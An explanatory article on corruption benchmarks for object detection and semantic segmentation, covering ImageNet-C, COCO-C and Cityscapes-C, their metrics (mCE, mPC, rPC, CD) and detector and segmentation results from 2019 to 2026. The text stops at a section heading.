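# Corruption benchmarks for object detection, segmentation and 3D scenes

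## What is a corruption benchmark, and what changes when the task is to locate things?

A corruption benchmark is a standard test of how well a computer vision model works on damaged input. Its makers add artificial noise, blur, fog or compression to every image in an existing test set with known correct answers, then run the model again. The answers stay the same, so a fall in the score comes from the damage. "Corruption" here covers only synthetic changes that are not tailored to a particular model, unlike an adversarial example, which is an image altered slightly to fool one classifier.

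Most later work follows the pattern set by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, tests image classifiers, which name the main object in a photograph. Within months, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) extended it to models that also have to find the objects, in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. Researchers have since built versions for street scenes, 3D geometry and laser sensors. Much of the motive came from driving. A car's camera has to work in snow and at night, but labelled pictures of such conditions are hard to get, and synthetic corruption offered an easier substitute. The standard street-scene dataset, presented by Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, deliberately has no heavy rain or snow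 because they thought such weather needed datasets of its own.

### The ImageNet-C recipe

Hendrycks and Dietterich started with the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. They applied 15 types of corruption to these images at five severity levels, from weak (1) to strong (5), producing 75 damaged versions of the set. They also supplied one extra corruption type per group for researchers to use when tuning a method before the final test.

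| Group | Test corruptions | Extra type for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Each operator is a short piece of image processing. The software library YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the original code, and its settings for ordinary photographs show how four of the operators work:

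- Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every colour value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation rises from 0.08 at severity 1 to 0.38 at severity 5.
- Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a small disc around it. The disc's radius grows from 3 to 10 pixels.
- Fog lays a random cloud pattern over the picture and rescales the brightness.
- JPEG compression saves the image at a very low quality setting, from 25 down to 7, and opens it again.

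The fog operator ignores distance, which matters in street scenes. The code multiplies the cloud pattern by a weight, adds it to the image, then scales the sum back into the normal brightness range. At severity 1 the weight is 1.5, so an image whose brightest value is 1 keeps 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, of its original contrast. At severity 5 the weight is 3 and it keeps 25%. (Severities 3 and 4 share the same weight and differ only in how patchy the cloud is.) Because the calculation doesn't use distance, a lorry five metres away gets, on average, as much fog as one two hundred metres away. This makes fog a 2D corruption, one that a program computes from the image alone.

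The recipe also discourages training on the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how models handle corruptions they were not trained on, so they asked anyone who did train on the test corruptions to declare it. They allowed training with other distortions and the usual cropping and mirroring. Michaelis and colleagues later worded the rule more strictly for detection, saying that training should use none of the supplied corruptions. Both versions are meant to prevent a model fitted to these particular corruptions from looking more robust than it is.

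### How ImageNet-C turns 75 results into one

Some corruptions do more harm than others at the same nominal severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compared every model with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Write $E^{f}_{s,c}$ for the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error for one type is

$$CE^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

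and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the plain average of the 15 values:

$$mCE^{f} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} CE^{f}_{c}$$

AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a common network from 2015, scores 76.7%, which means that the ratio of its error rate to AlexNet's, averaged over the corruption types, is about three quarters. The score is not the share of damaged images that ResNet-50 misclassifies. "Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" notes that any baseline would serve in place of AlexNet.

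A model can get a good mCE just because it makes few errors on clean images. To separate clean accuracy from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 has a much lower clean error than AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), but its relative mCE is 105%, so corruption raises its error slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better architectures had barely changed corruption robustness itself. Models can also rank differently on clean error and mCE. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50, at 25.6%, but a better mCE, at 73.4%.

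### From naming to locating

Classification gives one answer for a whole picture, while other tasks also require the model to locate things. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014), which introduced one of the main detection datasets, describes object detection as stating that an object of some class is present and locating it, usually with a rectangle called a bounding box. Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, sky or person to every pixel but does not separate one person from the next. Depth estimation predicts each pixel's distance from the camera, and evaluators score it by the gap between the predicted and true distances.

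Detection and segmentation share a basic measure called intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap divided by the area the two cover together. If a car fills a box 100 pixels square and a detector returns a box of the right size but 4 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 96 × 100 = 9,600 pixels and the combined area is 10,400, so the IoU is 0.92. For a distant car that fills a box 20 pixels square, the same 4-pixel error gives an overlap of 320 pixels and a combined area of 480, so the IoU drops to 0.67.

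How much this matters depends on the IoU threshold. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and evaluators count a box as correct if its IoU with a real object of that class is high enough. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Accepting boxes of lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes that trade-off in a single number. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark uses AP50, which sets the IoU threshold at 0.50, while COCO's main score averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 (see the metric table in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*). The near car and the distant car count equally as correct detections under AP50, but the near one passes nine of COCO's ten thresholds and the distant one passes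 four.

For segmentation, Cordts and colleagues compute IoU for each class from pixel counts over the whole test set:

$$IoU = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here TP counts the pixels the model correctly assigns to the class, FP those it wrongly assigns to it and FN those it misses. Averaging IoU over classes gives mIoU, the usual main score. *Semantic Segmentation for Urban-Scene Images* (2021) notes that a good IoU does not necessarily mean accurate boundaries. Cordts and colleagues tested a fixed map that assigns each position its most frequent training label, and it reached an mIoU of roughly 10%. A score near that level under heavy corruption is about what a model could get without using the image.

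### Why locating is a different test

A class label applies to the whole image, so "dog" is still the right answer after an elastic transformation stretches part of a photograph of a dog. But a box or pixel mask refers to particular coordinates, and a corruption that moves image content can leave the original annotation in the wrong place. The model may then lose points for locating the object correctly. Noise and JPEG compression do not cause this problem because they leave objects where they were.

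Object size also changes the test. ImageNet photographs tend to have one prominent subject, while Lin and colleagues deliberately collected cluttered everyday scenes for COCO, with 7.7 labelled objects per image against 3.0 in ImageNet. The defocus disc at severity 5 is about 20 pixels across. A dog that fills half the frame is still recognisable after this blur, but the distant car in the example above is no wider than the disc. The first detection results are consistent with this effect of size. Michaelis and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, kept about half of its clean AP on corrupted COCO images and a third on corrupted Cityscapes, whose street scenes contain many small objects. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the extra loss comes from size.

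Segmentation scores can hide the same problem. mIoU is computed from pixel counts, and a pedestrian who appears ten times taller covers about a hundred times as many pixels. A corruption could therefore erase most of the distant pedestrians and hardly change the score for the class. Cordts and colleagues saw this weakness when they designed Cityscapes, and added a second measure, iIoU, that gives extra weight to the pixels of small people and vehicles. They then halved the resolution of the correct label maps, scaled them back up and scored the result as if it were a model's output. The ordinary IoU hardly changed, but the iIoU clearly fell.

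Detection also leaves more room for error than classification. A Cityscapes image contains on average 7.0 people and 11.8 vehicles. A detector can miss one of them, report one that is not there, put a box in the wrong place or give a correct box the wrong label. AP combines all of these errors into one number, although a driver would not consider a missed cyclist and a loose box around a parked van similar failures. The flat fog overlay is also a much cruder imitation of fog when objects are at many distances than when there is a single subject near the camera.

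### What a corruption score could be for

The reason to run such a test is interest in something outside it, which can be called deployment robustness: a system's performance over the conditions it meets in service. For a car, that means the real mix of clear days, darkness, drizzle, low sun and dirty lenses on the roads where it drives. Hendrycks and Dietterich had something close to this in mind. They defined a classifier's corruption robustness as its expected accuracy over a set of corruptions $C$,

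$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is an image from the test distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ its correct label, and the probability of drawing each corruption approximates how often it occurs in the world. The mCE gives all 15 types the same weight. Three of them are forms of pixel noise, so noise makes up a fifth of the score whether or not a fifth of a camera's bad images are noisy.

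A corruption score can be used to estimate how far performance will fall in real use. This is the most demanding use of the score because the types of damage, their strength and their frequency must all resemble the real ones. For detection, Michaelis and colleagues presented a diverse set of unseen corruptions as a useful approximation for predicting performance in rain, snow, fog and darkness.

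A benchmark score can be wrong about the size of the fall and still put models in the right order, which is enough for a buyer choosing between two detectors. Hendrycks and Dietterich offered ImageNet-C partly as a guide to which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. But the order depends on which corruptions go into the average. In their results, where lower is better, ResNet-18 scores 84.7% and the older VGG-19 scores 88.9%, and about a third of that gap comes from pixelation alone. On fog, VGG-19 is better, at 75% against 78%, so the ranking reverses for someone who cares about foggy roads and never sees a pixelated image. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that designers choosing a benchmark's corruptions should also account for overlap, which occurs when robustness to one corruption goes along with robustness to another.

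The remaining use is diagnosis, which means finding out which conditions break a model. For this, the separate results matter and the average helps little. Software for testing AI systems already works in a similar way. For example, AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* applies operators such as rain, fog and snow to a user's own test images, at five severity levels each, and calculates the model's accuracy. Such a result can justify a closer look at a weakness without any claim about how often the condition occurs.

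Even when a benchmark is used for diagnosis, its corruption names and severity levels need careful interpretation. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, describe corruption benchmarks as algorithmic stress tests and point out that "severity 3" can mean quite different amounts of distortion for different operators. A model that does worse on fog than on noise at that level may do so only because the fog distorts the image more. They also use blur to show how names can mislead, because a detector that handles the "Gaussian blur" operator may still fail when the camera moves during the exposure or the lens is out of focus.

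## How was the ImageNet-C recipe applied to object detection?

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the same five severity levels, to three existing detection datasets and kept the original bounding boxes. Most of their new work was on software that could handle detection images and a new way of scoring.

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* uses general image corruptions instead of simulated weather because nobody can list in advance every condition a car will meet. Earlier work had modelled fog, rain, snow and nightfall separately. The paper argues that a detector able to withstand every possible corruption should also handle weather. Since testing every corruption is impossible, it uses a diverse set of fifteen as an approximation. Fifteen types are a small sample of all possible image damage, so the approximation needs supporting evidence,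 and the paper provides some from real driving images (the BDD100K dataset) and simulated fog. It also invites other researchers to add more corruption types.

### Three datasets and one software library

Each benchmark corrupts labelled images on which researchers usually report results. PASCAL-C uses the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, COCO-C the COCO 2017 validation set and Cityscapes-C the Cityscapes validation set. PASCAL and COCO were the most common datasets for general detection, and Cityscapes served for street scenes. The full test takes a lot of computing. With 15 corruptions at five severity levels, COCO's 5,000 validation images become 375,000 for each detector to process.

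The original ImageNet-C code could not process object detection datasets. It used fixed image dimensions, a fixed number of colour channels and separate functions for each classification dataset, and many of its operators expected square images. Detection images come in many shapes, and cropping them to squares would cut off objects at the edge, so Michaelis and colleagues rewrote the operators to accept any size. For example, the frost operator adds part of a frost photograph to the image, and their version enlarges the photograph if the image is bigger. They also made the code accept greyscale images, which make up 2–3% of PASCAL and COCO. Motion blur and snow had relied on a separate program, ImageMagick, which they replaced with their own Python code.

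Anyone could install the corruptions with a single command. The evaluation code also went into MMDetection, a widely used collection of ready-made detectors, and much of the later work on corrupted COCO uses that toolbox.

### How mPC and rPC work

ImageNet-C counts classification errors, but a detector's result is an average precision. Write $P_{c,s}$ for a detector's score on images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. On PASCAL, $P$ is AP50, and on COCO and Cityscapes it is COCO's stricter AP. The mean performance under corruption is

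$$mPC = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s}$$

where 75 is the number of combinations of corruption and severity level. Dividing mPC by the score on the original images gives the relative performance under corruption:

$$rPC = \frac{mPC}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

For example, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone (the network that extracts image features for the rest of the detector) has an AP of 36.3 on clean COCO images. Its 75 corrupted scores average 18.2, which is 18.1 points lower, so its rPC is 18.2/36.3, or about 50%.

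mPC is a plain average of AP values, whereas the mCE of ImageNet-C uses AlexNet as a reference model to adjust for the difficulty of each corruption. A corruption that pushes every detector's AP close to zero therefore has almost no effect on the mPC ranking, while one on which detectors differ widely has a large effect. The average also hides how the losses are spread across conditions. An rPC of 50% could mean that every condition halves AP, or that half the conditions have no effect and the other half reduce AP to zero.

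The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC, but a submission must also report the clean score and rPC. Both mPC and rPC can mislead on their own. Like mCE, mPC can improve just because a model does better on clean images, while rPC can rise because the clean score has dropped. When Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN only on images repainted in the style of artworks, its rPC on COCO rose to 65.6%, but its mPC fell to 14.1 because its clean AP was down to 21.5. The detector trained on the original images would therefore be the better choice for corrupted images, despite its lower rPC.

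### What detectors lost in 2019

The same design, Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, kept 60.4% of its clean score on PASCAL-C, 50.2% on COCO-C and 33.4% on Cityscapes-C. Its score fell from 80.5 to 48.6 on PASCAL and from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues attributed this pattern to PASCAL's rather simple images and the many small objects in Cityscapes.

Part of the gap between PASCAL and the other two datasets may come from the metric, since AP50 counts slightly loose boxes as correct, while the same boxes lower the score under COCO's AP. COCO and Cityscapes are easier to compare because both use the stricter AP and their clean scores are almost identical (36.3 and 36.4). The detector lost 18.1 points on COCO and 24.2 on Cityscapes under corruption, so neither the metric nor the starting level can explain that difference. Small objects are a plausible cause, but the training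 schedules also differed. Separate scores for small, medium and large objects, which researchers often report for COCO, would test more directly whether object size explains the difference.

Cityscapes also gave an early example of corruption changing a ranking. Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to outline each object, had a higher detection score than Faster R-CNN on clean images (37.5 against 36.4) but a lower mPC under corruption (11.7 against 12.2). The result shows that a small advantage on clean images does not guarantee one on corrupted images, but it is weak evidence about the two designs because the gap is small and the scores come from single trained networks without error bars.

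Corruption reduced accuracy on instance segmentation, which requires a separate pixel mask for every object, about as much as on box detection. Mask R-CNN kept 49.1% of its clean segmentation AP on COCO and 30.5% on Cityscapes.

### Better backbones helped more than better heads

The detector's head uses the features from the backbone to predict boxes, classes and sometimes masks. Michaelis and colleagues compared detectors that differed mainly in the backbone or mainly in the head. The table gives their COCO results and adds the loss in AP points, calculated by subtraction.

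| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 32x4d | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 55.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 64x4d | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 50.1% |
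| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101, 64x4d | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

Stronger backbones raised the rPC of Faster R-CNN from 50.2% to 56.6%. More elaborate heads left rPC near 50%, even when they raised the clean score by a similar amount. Cascade R-CNN, for example, refines its boxes in several steps. With the same backbone, its AP was 4.1 points higher than Faster R-CNN's on clean images, but only 1.9 points higher on corrupted ones.

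Detectors that perform about equally well on clean images can differ in how well they handle corrupted ones. Cascade Mask R-CNN with the basic backbone has a clean AP of 41.2, and Faster R-CNN with the strongest backbone has 41.3, but their mean performance under corruption (mPC) is 20.7 and 23.4, respectively.

All four versions of Faster R-CNN lost about 18 AP points under corruption, so stronger backbones had a higher rPC only because their clean scores were higher. Michaelis and colleagues described this loss as a fixed penalty that held for every corruption type except the blurs. Subtracting 18.1 points from a clean score of 41.3 gives an rPC of 56%, almost exactly what the strongest version achieved. The backbone's improvement on clean images carried over in full to corrupted ones, whereas only about half of Cascade R-CNN's improvement did.

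Their explanation is that a more sophisticated head cannot recover information that the corruption has already removed from the features it receives. A further test supports this view. In Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, they replaced some of the backbone's filters with deformable convolutions, which adapt their shape to the image. Clean AP rose to 40.0 and mPC to 22.4, for an rPC of 56.1%. Cascade R-CNN had a slightly higher clean AP, but its mPC was 2.3 points lower.

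Hybrid Task Cascade, the strongest detector tested, reached an rPC of 64.7%. It combined a stronger backbone with a better head and extra training data, so we can't tell from its result which of these helped. It lost 17.9 points under corruption, about the same as Faster R-CNN. Its high rPC therefore reflects its high clean score, and the totals don't suggest that it was especially resistant to corruption.

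### Where detectors stand in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors find many more objects in clean images, and researchers have tested many of them on corrupted COCO. However, few of the results can be compared with the 2019 figures. A score is comparable with mPC only if it is the unweighted average of AP over the same 15 corruptions at all five severity levels.

Set-ups vary across four studies. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tested 61 detectors in a large survey of robustness. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used COCO-C to evaluate a training method. Becker and colleagues tested four recent detectors on COCO-Degradation, the benchmark that accompanies their taxonomy of image damage. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tested detectors from the same families while developing a monitor that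 warns when an image is degraded.

| Study | Corruptions | Severity | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelis and colleagues | 15 | 1–5 | Mean of 75 AP values |
| *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* | 15, plus 8 from a newer set | 3 | Worst single AP |
| Yang and colleagues | COCO-C | Not listed in the results table | One corrupted AP per detector |
| Becker and colleagues, COCO-Degradation | 19 in the ImageNet-C style, plus 40 others | 1–5 | Separate AP for each type and level |
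| Becker and colleagues, mixed corruption | One per image, in rotation | 1–5 | One AP per level |

#### COCO-C scores from 2026

Yang and colleagues report their results in the format closest to the original. The table below shows the results for their detectors before they applied their own method. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Detector | Clean AP | COCO-C AP | Points lost | Share kept |
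|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 36.3 | 17.1 | 19.2 | 47% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.6 | 17.5 | 20.1 | 47% |
| Mask R-CNN | 38.1 | 18.0 | 20.1 | 47% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 40.5 | 18.9 | 21.6 | 47% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 41.1 | 19.3 | 21.8 | 47% |
| YOLOv5s | 39.8 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 50% |
| YOLOv8s | 46.1 | 25.5 | 20.6 | 55% |

This table is consistent with the finding about heads. The first five detectors have different heads but share a ResNet-50 backbone, and all keep 47% of their clean score. The two YOLO models, small versions of a family built for speed, keep more, but they differ from the other five in several respects, so the cause can't be determined from the table. YOLOv8s scores 8.5 points higher than Faster R-CNN on clean images and 8.0 points higher on corrupted ones. As in 2019, a detector that was much better overall lost about as many points as a weaker one.

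Comparing the two tables with each other is riskier. Faster R-CNN scored 18.2 under corruption in 2019 and 17.5 in 2026, but this doesn't mean the design became less robust. Its clean score was higher in 2026, so these are not the same trained network, and the averaging may differ too. The 0.7-point gap is also as large as some reported improvements. The method of Yang and colleagues raised Faster R-CNN's corrupted score from 17.5 to 18.2, the same as the ordinary version's score in 2019. Their before-and-after comparison is fair because both numbers come from the same set-up, but a reader who compared their improved score with the 2019 score would see no progress.

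The year of publication is also a poor guide. Hybrid Task Cascade, a heavy research model trained with extra data, had an mPC of 32.7 in 2019, well above that of the small model YOLOv8s in the 2026 table. The difference reflects the choice of detector more than progress in the field.

#### DetecBench and the worst case

DetecBench, the detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, asks for the lowest score a detector gets under any corruption at severity 3. Its main measure is

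$$GAM_3 = \min_{c} P_{c,3}$$

where GAM stands for "generalization ability measure". The set consists of the usual 15 corruptions and eight from 3D Common Corruptions, a later collection that uses scene depth for some of its effects. (The paper counts 25 corruptions in total but names 23.)

GAM is a detector's lowest score across the corruptions, so a single failure can determine it. A detector that scores 30 AP on 22 corruptions and 2 AP on the last has an average of 28.8 but a GAM of 2. In practice, detectors had reasonable scores on most corruptions, though clearly below the clean level, but failed almost completely on a few of the added ones, including two kinds of motion blur. All 61 detectors therefore had a very low GAM. The researchers defend the measure by arguing that these corruptions are realistic. A GAM near zero reflects a harder set of corruptions and a stricter summary, so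 it can't be read as a fall from the 50% of 2019.

The comparisons between detectors are more informative than the absolute scores. Detectors with better clean AP generally also did better in the worst case. The backbone again made a large difference. DINO and DDQ-DETR, two detectors that use transformers to predict boxes, did relatively well with a large Swin transformer backbone. With ResNet-50, they had decent clean scores but very poor robustness. Across the whole survey, transformer backbones clearly beat convolutional ones such as ResNet, although ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, came close.

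This agrees with the 2019 result and extends it to newer designs. It is less clear whether the transformer itself explains the robustness, because a large Swin backbone also has many more parameters than ResNet-50. The researchers found only a moderate link between parameter count and robustness and concluded that architecture matters more than size. A firmer answer would require comparing backbones of both types matched for size and training data.

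#### YOLO and RT-DETR on corrupted COCO

COCO-Degradation covers four newer real-time detectors, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR. Becker and colleagues ran each detector on all 5,000 COCO validation images for every corruption operator and severity level. For all four, AP fell further as severity rose, and the size of the loss depended heavily on the corruption. At the same nominal severity level, the ImageNet-C operators generally did more harm than distortions designed for research on how people judge image quality.

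An average over only the ImageNet-C part would still not be an mPC, because that part's 19 operators include the four that the 2019 benchmark reserved for validation. If a detector averaged 20 AP on the 15 test corruptions and 28 AP on the other four, its average over all 19 would be 21.7 AP, and the same detector would seem to have improved.

The mixed-corruption test gives each image one corruption type and keeps it at every level, so a full run takes 25,000 images instead of 375,000. But computing AP involves ranking all the boxes in a test set by confidence, so when noisy and foggy images share a set, confident mistakes on the noisy images can rank above correct boxes on the foggy ones. The AP of the mixture is therefore generally not the mean of the separate APs. The test can still show how a given detector's performance falls from one level to the next, and performance fell steadily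 in all the detector families that Becker and colleagues tried.

A detector may return few or no boxes on a badly degraded image and give no sign that anything is wrong, which is the reason for building a monitor. The scores in this section don't measure whether a detector can signal such a failure. AP accounts for missed objects only because the benchmark has the correct answers. A car on the road doesn't have those answers, so an empty list of detections could mean either that the street is clear or that the image is too degraded for the detector to find anything.

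Researchers have also applied the recipe to more specialised tasks. Becker and colleagues list WISE-OD, a 2025 benchmark for infrared detectors, as using the same corruption operators. In *COD10K-C*, Sayem (2026) applied eight corruptions at five severity levels to 2,026 pictures of camouflaged objects, but trained the proposed model on the same eight types, which the rules of the 2019 detection benchmark forbid.

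## What did corruption tests show about driving segmentation?

Kamann and Rother (2019) also applied the ImageNet-C approach to semantic segmentation in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*. They trained networks on clean images and tested them on almost 400,000 corrupted images, made from the validation sets of Cityscapes (500 street scenes), PASCAL VOC 2012 (1,449 images) and ADE20K (2,000 images of varied scenes, with 150 classes). In 2026, Yang and colleagues still cited a later version of the study alongside ImageNet-C and the 2019 detection benchmark.

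Kamann and Rother mainly tested DeepLabv3+, a leading segmentation network at the time. A multi-scale module after its backbone combines information from small and large areas, and a decoder predicts the class of each pixel. They fitted the network with six backbones, from the lightweight MobileNet-V2 to the much larger Xception-71, and compared it with six networks of other designs, including PSPNet and GSCNN.

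### Two tests called Cityscapes-C

Researchers use the name "Cityscapes-C" for both a detection test and a segmentation test, but the two contain different corruptions. The detection version has the 15 test corruptions of ImageNet-C, while Kamann and Rother's segmentation version has 19 corruptions.

| Version | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Both | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise; defocus, frosted-glass and motion blur; snow, frost, fog, brightness; contrast, JPEG compression |
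| Detection only | Zoom blur, elastic transformation, pixelation |
| Segmentation only | Speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter, saturation; intensity-dependent noise, lens blur, lens distortion |

The detection and segmentation versions of Cityscapes-C share 12 corruptions. The segmentation version has seven others, of which four are types that ImageNet-C reserved for validation and three are new. A "Cityscapes-C score" is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher states the task and lists the corruptions.

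### Noise, blur and distortion modelled on cameras

Kamann and Rother liked the variety of the ImageNet-C operators but thought they lacked realism. They added three corruptions based on how cameras and lenses behave.

The first is intensity-dependent noise. Gaussian noise disturbs every part of an image equally, while real cameras produce more visible noise in dark areas. For a pixel with normalised brightness $\Phi_c$ in colour channel $c$, the new value is

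$$I_{c} = \log_2\left(2^{\Phi_c} + w_s\,(N_{\text{lum}} + N_{\text{chrom},c})\right)$$

where $N_{\text{lum}}$ and $N_{\text{chrom},c}$ are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the weight $w_s$ depends on the severity level. All three colour channels of a pixel share the same $N_{\text{lum}}$, which produces grey noise. Each channel gets its own $N_{\text{chrom},c}$, which produces coloured noise.

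The logarithm makes dark pixels noisier because it compresses high values more than low ones. If the weighted noise term is 0.1, a black pixel ($\Phi_c = 0$) changes by $\log_2(1.1)$, or about 0.14, while a white pixel ($\Phi_c = 1$) changes by about 0.07.

Kamann and Rother simulated lens blur on Cityscapes images using three point-spread functions, which describe how a lens spreads the light from a single point. They generated the functions with Zemax, an optical design program. The blur gets stronger and changes shape towards the edges of the image, whereas Gaussian blur is the same across the whole image.

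Lens distortion bends the image outwards from its centre, as a wide-angle lens does. Software can correct this in a real camera, but never perfectly, because a lens changes with time and temperature, and resampling the image loses some detail. Engineers may therefore prefer to give the network the distorted image. The distortion moves objects, so Kamann and Rother warped the label maps in the same way.

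### Why did Gaussian noise do so much more harm?

DeepLabv3+ with an Xception-71 backbone has an mIoU of 78.6 on clean Cityscapes images. Lens blur lowers it to 76.4, lens distortion to 71.0, intensity-dependent noise to 50.2, and Gaussian noise to 14.9.

The realistic corruptions and the ImageNet-C operators differ in strength as well as realism, so these numbers aren't enough to conclude that the ImageNet-C operators exaggerate the danger or that realistic corruptions are fairly harmless. The table lists Xception-71's scores beside the signal-to-noise ratio that Kamann and Rother measured for each noise type. A higher ratio means weaker noise. The study averages all noise scores over severities 1 to 3 only, because noise did so much damage.

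| Noise type | Signal-to-noise ratio at severities 1, 2 and 3 | Xception-71 mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity-dependent | 20.5, 18.6, 14.4 | 50.2 |
| Speckle | 17.0, 14.5, 9.8 | 41.2 |
| Shot | 14.2, 10.5, 7.4 | 19.4 |
| Gaussian | 13.2, 9.9, 6.8 | 14.9 |
| Impulse | 11.2, 8.1, 6.4 | 10.8 |

The stronger the type of noise, the lower the mIoU. Even the weakest Gaussian noise, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 13.2, is stronger than the strongest intensity-dependent noise that counted towards the score, with a ratio of 14.4. Strength alone could therefore explain the ranking. A fairer test would compare intensity-dependent noise at severity 5 with Gaussian noise at severity 3, because their ratios are similar (7.1 and 6.8).

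The same caution applies to blur, because the simulated lens keeps most of a point's light in one small spot and its images stay fairly sharp. Defocus blur removes far more detail and lowers Xception-71's score to 60.9. The small loss under lens blur shows that the network tolerates a mild lens defect, but it is little evidence of how the network would cope with a badly focused camera.

Corruption strength also varies between datasets. On PASCAL VOC, Gaussian noise lowers Xception-71's mIoU from 76.7 to 56.6, a much smaller loss than on Cityscapes. The signal-to-noise ratio at severity 1 is 18.6 on PASCAL VOC and 13.2 on Cityscapes, probably because the street scenes are darker. PASCAL VOC also has fewer small objects, so noise strength may explain only part of the difference.

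Among the other corruptions, Xception-71 scored lowest on Cityscapes under snow (18.8), frost (20.2) and JPEG compression (40.2). It scored much higher under fog (64.1) and brightness changes (68.0). Kamann and Rother observed that corruptions that destroy fine texture generally reduce performance more than those that largely preserve it.

Averages over whole images can hide dangerous mistakes. On blurred images, the networks made more errors, especially on distant objects, and overlooked people or confused them with similar classes such as cyclists. In one blurred example, Xception-71 labelled large areas of road as pavement.

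### How Corruption Degradation works

To compare networks, Kamann and Rother adapted the ImageNet-C metrics. They define degradation as $D = 1 - \text{mIoU}$. Their Corruption Degradation (CD) is the corruption error of ImageNet-C with degradation in place of the error rate and a chosen reference network in place of AlexNet. The relative version (rCD) subtracts each network's degradation on clean images first. For network $f$, corruption $c$ and severity level $s$, it is

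$$rCD^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(D^{f}_{s,c} - D^{f}_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(D^{\text{ref}}_{s,c} - D^{\text{ref}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

For noise, both sums stop at severity 3. Lower values are better, and a value below 1 (100%) means the network did better than the reference.

Fog on Cityscapes gives an example, with MobileNet-V2 as an illustrative reference. Xception-71 scores 78.6 on clean images and 64.1 in fog, while MobileNet-V2 scores 72.0 and 47.4. Then

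$$CD = \frac{1 - 0.641}{1 - 0.474} = \frac{0.359}{0.526} \approx 0.68$$

$$rCD = \frac{0.786 - 0.641}{0.720 - 0.474} = \frac{0.145}{0.246} \approx 0.59$$

Measured by CD, Xception-71 has about two thirds of the reference's degradation in fog. Part of that advantage comes from its better performance on clean images. The rCD compares only the points lost to fog, which were 14.5 for Xception-71 and 24.6 for the reference.

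Both values depend on the choice of reference. Kamann and Rother used MobileNet-V2 as the reference for comparing backbones, ICNet for comparing networks of other designs, and each unmodified network for judging changes to its own architecture. A CD of 95% from one of these comparisons can't be compared with a CD of 95% from another.

The rCD also becomes unstable when the reference model's score barely drops. Under lens blur, ICNet, the reference, loses only 0.7 points and DilatedNet loses 7.5, which gives DilatedNet an rCD of about 1,118%. For this reason, Kamann and Rother left out lens blur when they averaged over corruptions to compare backbones.

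### Does robustness rise with clean performance?

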